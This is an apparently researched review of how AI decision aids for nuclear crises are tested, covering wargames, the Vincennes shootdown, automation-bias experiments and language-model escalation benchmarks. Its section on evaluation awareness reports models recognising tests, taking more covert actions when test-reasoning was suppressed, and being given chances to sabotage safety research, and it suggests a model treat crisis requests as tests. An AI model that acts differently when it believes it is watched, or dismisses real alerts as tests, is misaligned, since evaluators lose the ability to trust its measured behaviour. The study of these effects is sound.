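1. The designers write one crisis and decide what they will count, for example whether a team orders a strike.
2. They assign teams at random to play with the aid or without it. Chance then spreads the hawkish and the cautious players roughly evenly between the groups.
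3. Every team starts from the same situation and receives the same reports. The only planned difference is the aid.
4. The designers compare how often the two groups ordered a strike.
5. They run the game again with new teams and an aid that gives wrong advice.

Unlike a real crisis, a game can be replayed many times from the same starting point with different choices, but the results show only what happens in the game.

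Wargames are easiest to justify for problems that have no known right answer and require several people to act on partial information over many turns. Rautenbach cites scholars who argue that players behave more like their real counterparts than survey respondents do, because players' choices have consequences within the game. That is plausible, but nobody can check it for a nuclear crisis because there is almost no real behaviour to compare it with.

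Critics can object that wargames are played too few times to measure an aid's effect. Suppose 10% of teams would order a strike without the aid and 30% would with it. The designers would need about 62 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With five players to a team, that is about 620 people for one version of one crisis. Rautenbach expects simpler games to allow dozens or even hundreds more plays than traditional ones, but simplification may remove the allies, the tired staff and the garbled messages that make an aid dangerous.

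Players also know that nobody will die, which can distort absolute figures more than comparisons between groups. If the lack of danger makes both groups ten percentage points more willing to strike, the difference between them stays the same. But the comparison is distorted too if fear changes how people use the aid. A frightened officer might check every indicator twice, or seize on the first clear answer.

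The hardest objection to answer is that the designer shapes the result. The designer decides how often the aid is wrong, how obvious its mistakes are and how the enemy responds to a strike. In Wolfe's Svalbard game, the instructions penalised escalation, which may be why the simulated Russia was so calm. A designer who believes that AI causes wars could write an aid that keeps recommending strikes. Publishing the rules lets others see such choices but doesn't remove their effect. It would be better to have several teams, including the aid's developer and a known sceptic, write crises separately and see whether the aid has the same effect in all of them.

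### What Aegis showed the crew of the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with about 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracking, displays and weapons control. Later writers disagree about what Aegis showed the crew. Kahn and colleagues write that it correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner but the crew rejected the identification, which would make the disaster a case of algorithm aversion.

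The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts them. In it, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff writes that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. People had to do that. A crew member first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy", following a standing instruction for aircraft coming from Iran. Another later tagged it on the large screen as an F-14, an Iranian fighter.

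The investigators could compare the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes:

| | What the ship's system recorded | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending, in the last half-minute before he decided to fire |
| Identification signal | Only Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Mode II, with a code that Iranian F-14s had used |
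| Type of aircraft | No identification by Aegis itself | F-14 |

The data were accurate, but the Mode III signal did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner, because a military pilot could also send one.

The Mode II signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport that Flight 655 had just left. An operator had pointed a separate receiver at the airport and did not move it as the airliner flew away. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that a sailor checked the published flight schedule but overlooked Flight 655, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the flight was late.

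The altitude error is harder to explain. Each operator's console showed the altitude as a number, but the large screens the captain used could not show it in real time. One operator kept announcing that the aircraft was descending when his own console showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without looking at the console in front of him. He said of the men who had reported it, "I had no reason to doubt them". Navy medical experts suggested that the operator was convinced an F-14 was attacking and had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

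The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and one of its guns had jammed. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. The chairman thought the error probably didn't settle the decision, while the regional commander wrote that the last report "may have been pivotal". The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

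The disaster is therefore a poor example of either automation bias or algorithm aversion. The crew trusted one another's reports over an accurate display that few of them were looking at, so testing the radar would have revealed no fault.

A second American ship, the USS *Sides*, was about 18 miles away. Its captain noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet, judged that it was not a threat and turned his attention elsewhere. Comparing the two ships is unfair, because the *Sides* was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it. In a simulator, two crews can face the same aircraft during the same gun battle.

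### TADMUS

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes how researchers first watched experienced officers handle simulated coastal missions with the Navy's existing displays. The officers mixed up track numbers and sometimes remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one. They also kept to their first assessment of an aircraft when new information contradicted it.

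These are much the same mistakes the *Vincennes* crew made, which is some evidence that the simulator reproduced part of the strain of a real fight. But the researchers designed the programme with the *Vincennes* in mind, so the evidence isn't independent.

The prototype aid took data that the ship already had and presented it in a more usable form. It plotted each aircraft's altitude and distance over time, so an officer could see a climb without remembering earlier numbers. It also listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. The designers left as much of the decision as possible to the officers.

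Eight expert Navy teams tested an early version. The researchers focused on the captain and the tactical action officer, who together direct the ship's defence. Each team played two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the aid added, in an order that varied between teams, for a total of 32 runs. Because every team worked both with and without the aid, the results could not favour the aid simply because stronger teams had been assigned to use it.

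At set times the researchers asked each team which aircraft or ships mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five other experts. Teams with the aid picked out significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships early and midway through the scenarios. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. Teams with the aid were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking one another for basic data. The officers rated the aid's usefulness 5.97 out of 7.

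However, the aid did not change how often teams warned aircraft or pointed fire-control radar at them. Some of the experts argued that this was not a failure, because such actions can provoke the other side and a well-informed captain might prefer to wait. The researchers' standard for these actions was the rules of engagement, but the experts did not agree that following them more often was better.

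The results are evidence that the aid helped experienced officers notice threats sooner in this simulator. They are weak evidence of how often a crew would shoot down an airliner, the mistake that prompted the programme. Even if no team had fired on a neutral aircraft in the 16 runs with the aid, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 17% per run, and the true uncertainty is larger because the same eight teams played all 16.

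The programme's last experiment combined the aid with training. Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* describes a plan to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither, on four 30-minute scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. A later analysis found that teams with both made better decisions. But that comparison cannot separate the effect of the aid from that of the training, so a buyer who fielded the aid without the training would have no evidence that it helps. Five teams had used the aid without the training, but the researchers ran those sessions to refine their procedure.

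Johnston and colleagues also had trouble getting raters to agree on how well a team had performed, so they rewrote the scoring form, agreed detailed criteria and gave the raters a reference notebook. Human raters are needed even when a simulator records every button press, because someone still has to judge whether an order came too late.

### Rival predictions and full simulators

DARPA's RAID programme, which developed software for predicting an opponent's moves, compared its predictions with those of human staff. This comparison shows whether the software predicts better than the staff, but not whether it helps them predict better. For example, if the software is right 70% of the time and the staff 60%, staff who can tell which predictions to trust might reach 80% with its help. If they follow the software when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right, they could fall below 60%. To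 measure the software's effect on the staff, testers need a third group, in which staff see its predictions before making their own.

Engineers validate control rooms for nuclear power plants by testing them with real operating crews in full simulators, which is a nearly ideal way to test people and equipment together. The operators use realistic controls, and the simulator calculates how the reactor would respond. Testers can simulate a pump failure and see whether the crew finds the fault in time. The same method would suit the parts of a warning centre that follow known rules, such as sensors, screens and communication lines, but not advice on how a foreign government will react to an alert.

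### Friend or enemy aircraft?

A survey can test hundreds or thousands of people for the price of a few simulator sessions. In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn gave a task loosely similar to that of the *Vincennes* crew to 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The participants in China and Russia all lived in cities.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing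 testing.

Across the full sample, people were more likely to change their answer when they believed the adviser was well tested. Kahn and colleagues also describe a Dunning-Kruger-like pattern in automation bias, referring to the finding that people with a little knowledge are often the most overconfident. Knowledge of AI was generally low, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

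In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Public (702) | Cadets (236) |
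|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds with AI advice in which people switched to a wrong answer it suggested | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong, adjusted for background | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting right advice from the AI | 45.1% | 44.4% |

After adjustment for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and trust in it, a cadet's estimated odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 19% to 81% lower, because cadets made this mistake only 20 times.

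The public's practice score complicates the comparison because guessing between two answers gives 50%, so most of these people could barely do the task. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, so calling this "bias" is a little harsh. The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of ability.

The figures for algorithm aversion need even more care. Each of the 702 people did five easy rounds, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 1,580 easy rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues analysed 1,592, so they seem to have included rounds in which the person's first answer already agreed with the AI. Someone who was right from the start and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't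 separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The 45% rate of algorithm aversion is therefore not evidence that people reject nearly half of the good advice they receive.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain why the cadets did better, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students. They also came from one country instead of nine, and took the survey three years later, when AI was much more familiar. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed it.

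Cadets changed their answers about as often with an AI adviser (6.5% of cases) as with a human one (6.1%), and chance could easily explain the difference. Testing mattered much more to them. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was "extensively tested" and 4.6% when it was not. Among the public, the two rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, since a well-tested adviser normally deserves more trust. In the experiment, though, the researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so advice labelled as well tested was no more accurate. The cadets couldn't have known that, and their response was reasonable, but one sentence about testing nearly doubled the adviser's influence. Anyone who tells officers that an aid has passed extensive tests needs to be sure that the tests resembled the situation in which the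 officers will use it.

### An alarm that the data did not support

In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. They read about five crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done in the scenario.

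Some participants had no aid. Others saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military material, although Tao had controlled its content. The AI was reliable in all four early crises for one aided group, but for the other it failed once, giving an absurdly high risk for a calm situation. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

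| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No aid | 8.8% |
| Aid that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| Aid that had failed once | 9.1% |

These percentages are consistent with 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44. With groups this small, the true increase for the reliable aid, estimated at about 23 percentage points, could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 41.

The participants had little reason to trust the aid so much. Its assessment used only the 25 indicators that they could read for themselves. Four successes in a row are also weak evidence, because by the calculation behind the rule of three, they show only that the failure rate is probably below 53%.

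Tao concludes that letting people see an aid fail in training can protect them from automation bias. The idea is easy to apply and worth testing further, but the experiment measured its effect only in the fifth crisis, when the aid was wrong and ignoring it was the right choice. People who have seen the aid fail might also ignore a correct warning. A second version, in which the aid detects a real attack that a hurried reader would miss, would show whether the training made people better at judging the aid or just less willing to rely on it.

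Tao also acknowledges that no group received the same assessment from a human expert. Without such a group, the study can't show that people trusted the aid because it was a machine. The West Point results, in which human and AI advisers had almost the same influence, suggest that a confident human might have been just as persuasive. A false alarm is dangerous whether people believe it came from a human or a machine, so the distinction may matter to a warning centre mainly when it chooses a remedy. If people give in to any confident adviser, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI will solve only part of the problem.

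### Students and senior officials

About two-thirds of Tao's participants said they had no relevant expertise, and the cadets were about 23 years old. In a nuclear crisis, the users of a warning aid would be generals and heads of government.

There is little direct evidence on whether younger or less expert people use decision aids as senior officials would. The comparison of cadets with the public is a reason for caution, because even people of the same age and similar education differed by a factor of two in how often they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues defend cadets as a useful sample because the Army draws many of its future leaders from West Point, but they call for the same experiment with mid- and late-career officers. Thirty years of command could make an officer more willing to overrule a machine, or more used to accepting staff summaries.

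Tao cites research indicating that senior decision-makers may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. If so, all three launch rates in the experiment may be too high, but the gap between the groups is not necessarily too large. For example, reluctant leaders might launch in 1% of cases without an aid and 4% with one, which is a smaller gap in percentage points than in the experiment but a larger relative increase.

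Experience may also change how much an aid can help. Morrison and colleagues thought that TADMUS might have had larger effects on less experienced officers, since the experts were already used to the old displays. Testers who try an aid on students and then give it to experts could therefore overestimate its benefits. It is safest to test the aid on the people who will use it. An army can do this with medics and planners, but a president has little time for experiments. Testers may have to use former officials instead and check whether the officials' results differ from those of students playing the same game.

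### What a 12-minute survey can show about a crew under fire

The median cadet finished the West Point survey in 12 minutes, and the reward was worth 0.1% of the course grade. A survey like this is good for comparing ways of presenting advice. Because researchers assign versions at random, they can learn whether a sentence about testing, a confidence score or a different layout makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer. They can try twenty designs in a week and then test the best two in a simulator.

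The classroom experiment with cadets can't show how often a real crew would follow wrong advice. The cadets followed the AI's wrong advice about one time in twelve, with the evidence in front of them and a few seconds to look at it. The air-warfare adviser on the *Vincennes* also had the evidence in front of him, but he did not look at it. One case can't prove that stress made the difference, but it shows why nobody should assume that the cadets' rate would hold on a warship.

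The survey also left out much of what went wrong on the *Vincennes*. Each cadet worked alone and judged each aircraft separately. On the ship, the mistake grew over several minutes as one operator announced a fighter, others repeated it, and every later report seemed to confirm it. The survey could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has given no alert. These errors matter a great deal for a warning system that could miss an attack.

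A simulator can add many of the missing conditions. Testers could put a whole crew in a dark, noisy room, give it a second fight to handle, and let the aid be right for three days before its first mistake. They could also use the same wrong advice in the survey and the simulator. If the display that misled the fewest people in the survey also misled the fewest crews, surveys would be a sound way to choose between displays. If the displays ranked differently in the simulator, developers would have to do even their early testing with crews. Neither result would show how a crew behaves when it believes that the missiles are real.

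## Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can put a language model through the same simulated crisis hundreds of times, because the model starts each run with no memory of the last. A crew of officers can play it only a few times before they know what will happen. Researchers usually leave out the human user and study only the model's choices.

### Games and multiple-choice questions

In a game, a model plays the leader of a country for many turns. Both sides choose an action each turn, and software works out the consequences before they choose again. In a multiple-choice test, the model reads about one crisis and chooses once from a fixed list of responses.

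A game can show how behaviour changes as a conflict goes on. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated conflicts in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 chose targets to attack. An index of the civilian casualties that the models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A question about the first day alone would have missed this rise. But the turns of a game depend on one another, so they are not independent trials.

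A multiple-choice test makes it easier to find what causes a model's choices, because researchers can change one detail, such as the country, and keep everything else the same. But it leaves out most of diplomacy, because the model can only pick from the list, while a human adviser can suggest a private message or ask for more information.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) combines the two designs. Two invented countries compete for a resource called oranium. The model receives a script of nine increasingly hostile rounds and chooses only the tenth move. Only one country has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins it the game without retaliation. The study varied the language in which the model worked but kept the history the same, so a difference between languages can't reflect the merits of a strike. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a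 strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

### The studies of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) used a game in which one model played all eight countries in a crisis that lasted 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025) later reused the set-up and described it in detail in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*.

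Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in three starting situations. Every model escalated at first, and none had de-escalated by the end. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern, and a few ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base escalated most, but it was the only one of the five whose developers had not trained it on human ratings of its answers, so its results are weak evidence of how finished products behave.

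In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national-security experts a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. The experts were also playing a game, so the difference between their choices and the models' doesn't establish that the models were wrong.

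Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) let models reply in their own words and studied how consistent the answers were. They found that rewording a prompt, or rerunning it unchanged, changed the decisions. The models in all three studies are now several generations old, so the figures are only of historical interest.

### Payne's 21 games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides were invented nuclear powers, one with better technology and more warheads, the other with a larger army and an unpredictable leader. Because the crisis was invented, the models could not have learned its outcome from their training data, although the two leaders closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev.

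Every turn had the same steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be different.
4. The software revealed both actions at once and calculated who had gained ground.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne had given each action a number from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that the change was an accident.

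No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, not even a symbolic one. The most conciliatory option they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of cases. Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. After an action at the nuclear level, the other side de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six of them. A tester who had tried only the games without deadlines would have called GPT-5.2 cautious. The games with deadlines also had different stories, including one in which the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack, so the deadline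 may not be the whole cause. Payne acknowledges that the two effects can't be fully separated. Automated searches for failures could look for other conditions that change a model's behaviour this much.

### What the 95% figure counts

Payne's paper contains two different results of 95%, and each means 20 games out of 21.

| What happened in the game | Games |
|---|---|
| At least one side signalled that it might use nuclear weapons | 21 (100%) |
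| Both sides signalled it | 20 (95%) |
| At least one side reached the level labelled tactical nuclear use | 20 (95%) |
| At least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike | 16 (76%) |

Nuclear signalling and tactical nuclear use are different events that are easy to confuse. A King's College London press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the 95% figure for signalling in its title, then quotes Payne on tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. Both statements match the paper.

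The figure for nuclear use may be somewhat too high, because Payne counted every action numbered 450 or more as use. A limited nuclear strike is numbered 450, but a threat to destroy cities is numbered 850 and a final warning 950, so a side could pass the threshold without firing anything. According to Payne, models made such threats three times before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Even if nobody used one later in those games, 17 of the 21 games (81%) would still count. Accidents may account for some of those 17, since an accident that raises a threat against the opponent's forces by one step turns it into a limited strike.

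All-out nuclear war was much rarer. The models reached it three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and the accident rule escalated that choice to all-out war.

### What the games reward

Payne's rules gave the models an incentive to escalate. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Threats of a strategic strike had little effect until one side had used a nuclear weapon. In one briefing, the models were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". The models may have chosen nuclear weapons because they reason badly about war, or because they had identified a way to win under these rules. Payne could test this by rerunning the games with a rule that both sides lose if either uses a nuclear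 weapon.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue more broadly that the purpose of a wargame is to study human judgement, so games between language models provide data about the models but little about wars that humans control. They suspect that models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and few authors explain how to accept a defeat. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie acknowledge that it is uncertain.

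Their objection is a good reason not to use these games to predict wars. It is a weaker reason not to use them to test a decision aid, because the tester wants data about the model. But an aid advises a person, and Payne's games left out the person who might have rejected the advice. The 95% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often an AI adviser would lead to nuclear war. To find out how advice affects decisions, testers need human players, as in Tao's experiment with a false warning.

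### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues used the multiple-choice design and told the model that it was an adviser. Of their 151 scenarios, 76 are about escalation in a crisis. The others are divided equally among arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to respond when another country is building them.

In one escalation scenario, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. The model can recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. Jensen and colleagues put different countries in the leading role and, in some versions, added that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was an option. This produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 responses, and shuffled the options every time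 because models can favor certain positions in a list.

The models recommended a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the lowest rate, and GLM, from another Chinese developer, had the highest. Nearly all of these answers recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons. No model recommended using them in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude never did.

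This seems to contradict Payne's results, and GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Much of the gap may come from what the researchers counted. Payne counted games, which averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include it. The rest may come from the deadlines, the scoring and the way each side reacted to the other.

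Averaged over the eight models, the rate of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. In an earlier benchmark by Jensen and other colleagues, which covered foreign policy more generally, older models were most aggressive when they acted for the United States or Britain. These differences may reflect countries' actual policies rather than bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some of the models' answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

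A model's behavior on one subject did not reliably predict its behavior on another. GLM and Gemini both refused to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time, but only GLM was among the most forceful models in a crisis. Every model rejected building nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time, so a buyer who tested only that question would have found no useful difference between them.

### Tendencies and right answers

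The benchmark has no answer key, so the 23% rate can't be read as an error rate. Some strategists would advise a nuclear threat after losing half the arsenal, and others would call it reckless. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers for comparison, which makes the rate as hard to interpret as MYCIN's first approval scores were. If serving officers recommended nuclear threats in 30% of these scenarios, GLM's rate would be low by comparison.

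Testers can score a model's advice where the law gives a clear answer. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilian objects, so Drinkall could count violations. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. These choices are errors by a standard that armies already accept, but a model could meet that standard and still recommend a disastrous war.

The fixed list of options also affects the results. In a small check, Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above", and models chose it in 19% of answers on escalation. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Some apparent refusals to cooperate in the main test may therefore have been closer to conditional agreement.

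### Consistent advice can still be bad

All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts.

| Model | All five runs agreed | Runs mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
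| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

The 43% sounds worse than it is, because it requires five matching answers in a row. If a model gave its usual answer with the same probability *q* on every prompt, the probability that all five runs matched would be about *q*⁵. For that to equal 43%, *q* would have to be about 0.84, so an officer who asked once would have about a five-in-six chance of getting the usual answer. This is a simplification, because some prompts are much less stable than others.

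Inconsistency matters more when the answers are further apart. If a model switches between a conventional threat and a conventional attack, a staff officer might still learn something from both answers. But on 11% of the prompts, a model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another. These can hardly both be good advice on the same facts, and an officer who asks only once won't know that the other answer was possible. A trustworthy aid therefore has to be reasonably consistent.

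But an aid can be consistently wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it recommended nuclear use more often than any other, in 1.9% of its answers. An officer could remove much of an inconsistent model's randomness by running it five times and taking the majority answer, but this would not correct an error that the model makes every time.

### Whether better instructions help

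Elbaum and Panter tested whether users could make a model less aggressive without retraining it. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, in Rivera's 14-day game. First they lowered its *temperature*, which controls how random the model's word choices are. At temperature *T*, a word's original probability *p* becomes proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). A model that writes "negotiate" 60% of the time and "attack" 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 would write them 69% and 31% of the time at 0.5. Near zero, the model almost always picks the more likely word.

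They also tried adding passages of under 50 words to the instructions. The table shows the average escalation score per country over ten runs.

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
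| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter's experiment is too small to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. It used one model and one starting situation. Even the best versions were more hostile at the end of the 14 days than at the start. With the de-escalation instruction, the model took no nuclear action in ten runs, but by the calculation behind the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 26% of runs.

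The score also counts any reduction in force as an improvement, so a model that recommended doing nothing about an invasion would score very well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the countries achieved their aims. The experiment therefore shows that users can steer the advice, but not that the advice got better.

Users can also steer a model toward escalation. When Jensen and colleagues added their sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points, and the rates for GPT-5.2 and GLM rose by about four points. An alarmed officer might write something similar in a real crisis. Lowering the temperature has a similar limitation. It makes the model's most likely answer more common, so if that answer is a nuclear threat, a lower temperature would produce more threats.

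### Results for models that have been replaced

Neither Payne's study nor the one by Jensen and colleagues covers the newer models that the same developers have since released. Jensen and colleagues say their results hold only for the exact versions they used. The two studies therefore give no basis for assuming that a newer model is calmer, or more aggressive, than an older one in the same family.

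The scenarios and prompts are published, so anyone can repeat the test on a newer model. The drawback is that developers may include them in the training data of later models, on purpose or by accident. A military decision aid also adds its own instructions, documents and software tools to the underlying model, and any of these can change the model's answers. A buyer would therefore need to test the complete system and retest it after each update.

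### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and it may change how the model behaves. The model might be more careful because it expects its developers to read the answers, or more reckless because nobody gets hurt in a simulation.

Evaluators can count how often a model mentions, without prompting, that it may be in a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, did this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They placed models in simulated jobs at an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. These rates probably understate how often the models recognised a test, because a model can recognise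 one without mentioning it.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, directly asked twelve models which transcripts in a mixed set came from tests and which from real conversations. The models' AUC scores, the measure used earlier for triage rules, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well models recognize tests unprompted, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

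A third method is to look for signs in a model's internal activity that it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic that found such signs in about 26% of problems in a coding test and under 1% of real conversations. It also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which models took more covert actions after researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. Recognising a test can therefore change the behaviour that the test is meant to measure.

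None of these figures comes from a simulated war, but a nuclear crisis is probably especially easy to recognise as a test. Souly and colleagues distinguish clues in the surroundings, such as an unrealistic user, from clues in the task itself. They were largely able to remove the clues in the surroundings. On ordinary coding tasks, even the best model told their simulation from real use only 62% of the time. But the models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests, and Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for high-stakes tasks that models rarely perform in real life.

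Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of answers from language models about invented nuclear crises, while real requests for advice in one must be extremely rare. Given that base rate, a model should treat such a request as almost certainly a test, even if the details are convincing. Countries called Alpha and Beta, or a list of lettered options ending in a nuclear attack, make the test even easier to recognize. Sometimes researchers have to say that the crisis isn't real. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, several of the nine models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Their answers in the game may not show what they would tell an officer who asked directly.

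Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as the rate of some behaviour in tests minus its rate in real use. If a model recommends a reckless action in 5% of tests and the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. They prove that an average test score can't reveal the differential, however many tests it includes. Researchers have to compare tests with real use, which they can't do for advice in a nuclear crisis because that task exists only as a test.

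Souly and colleagues point out that tests can still be representative if a model would be just as suspicious in real use. This is only partly reassuring for a nuclear aid, because the model might then treat a real alert as another game. To see whether a model's advice depends on this belief, testers could tell it that the crisis is real in half of the runs and an exercise in the other half. If the recommendations differed, test results would be a poor guide to real advice. Identical recommendations, however, might only mean that the model never believed the crisis was real.

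## Stress testing

A scenario test covers only the situations its designers include. If Payne had never given his games a deadline, he would have missed most of GPT-5.2's nuclear escalation. In a stress test, people search for inputs, faults or conditions that make a system fail. They don't try to reproduce typical use, so they get a list of failures rather than a failure rate. This suits emergency aids, because nobody knows what typical use of them would look like.

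### Ways of making a system fail

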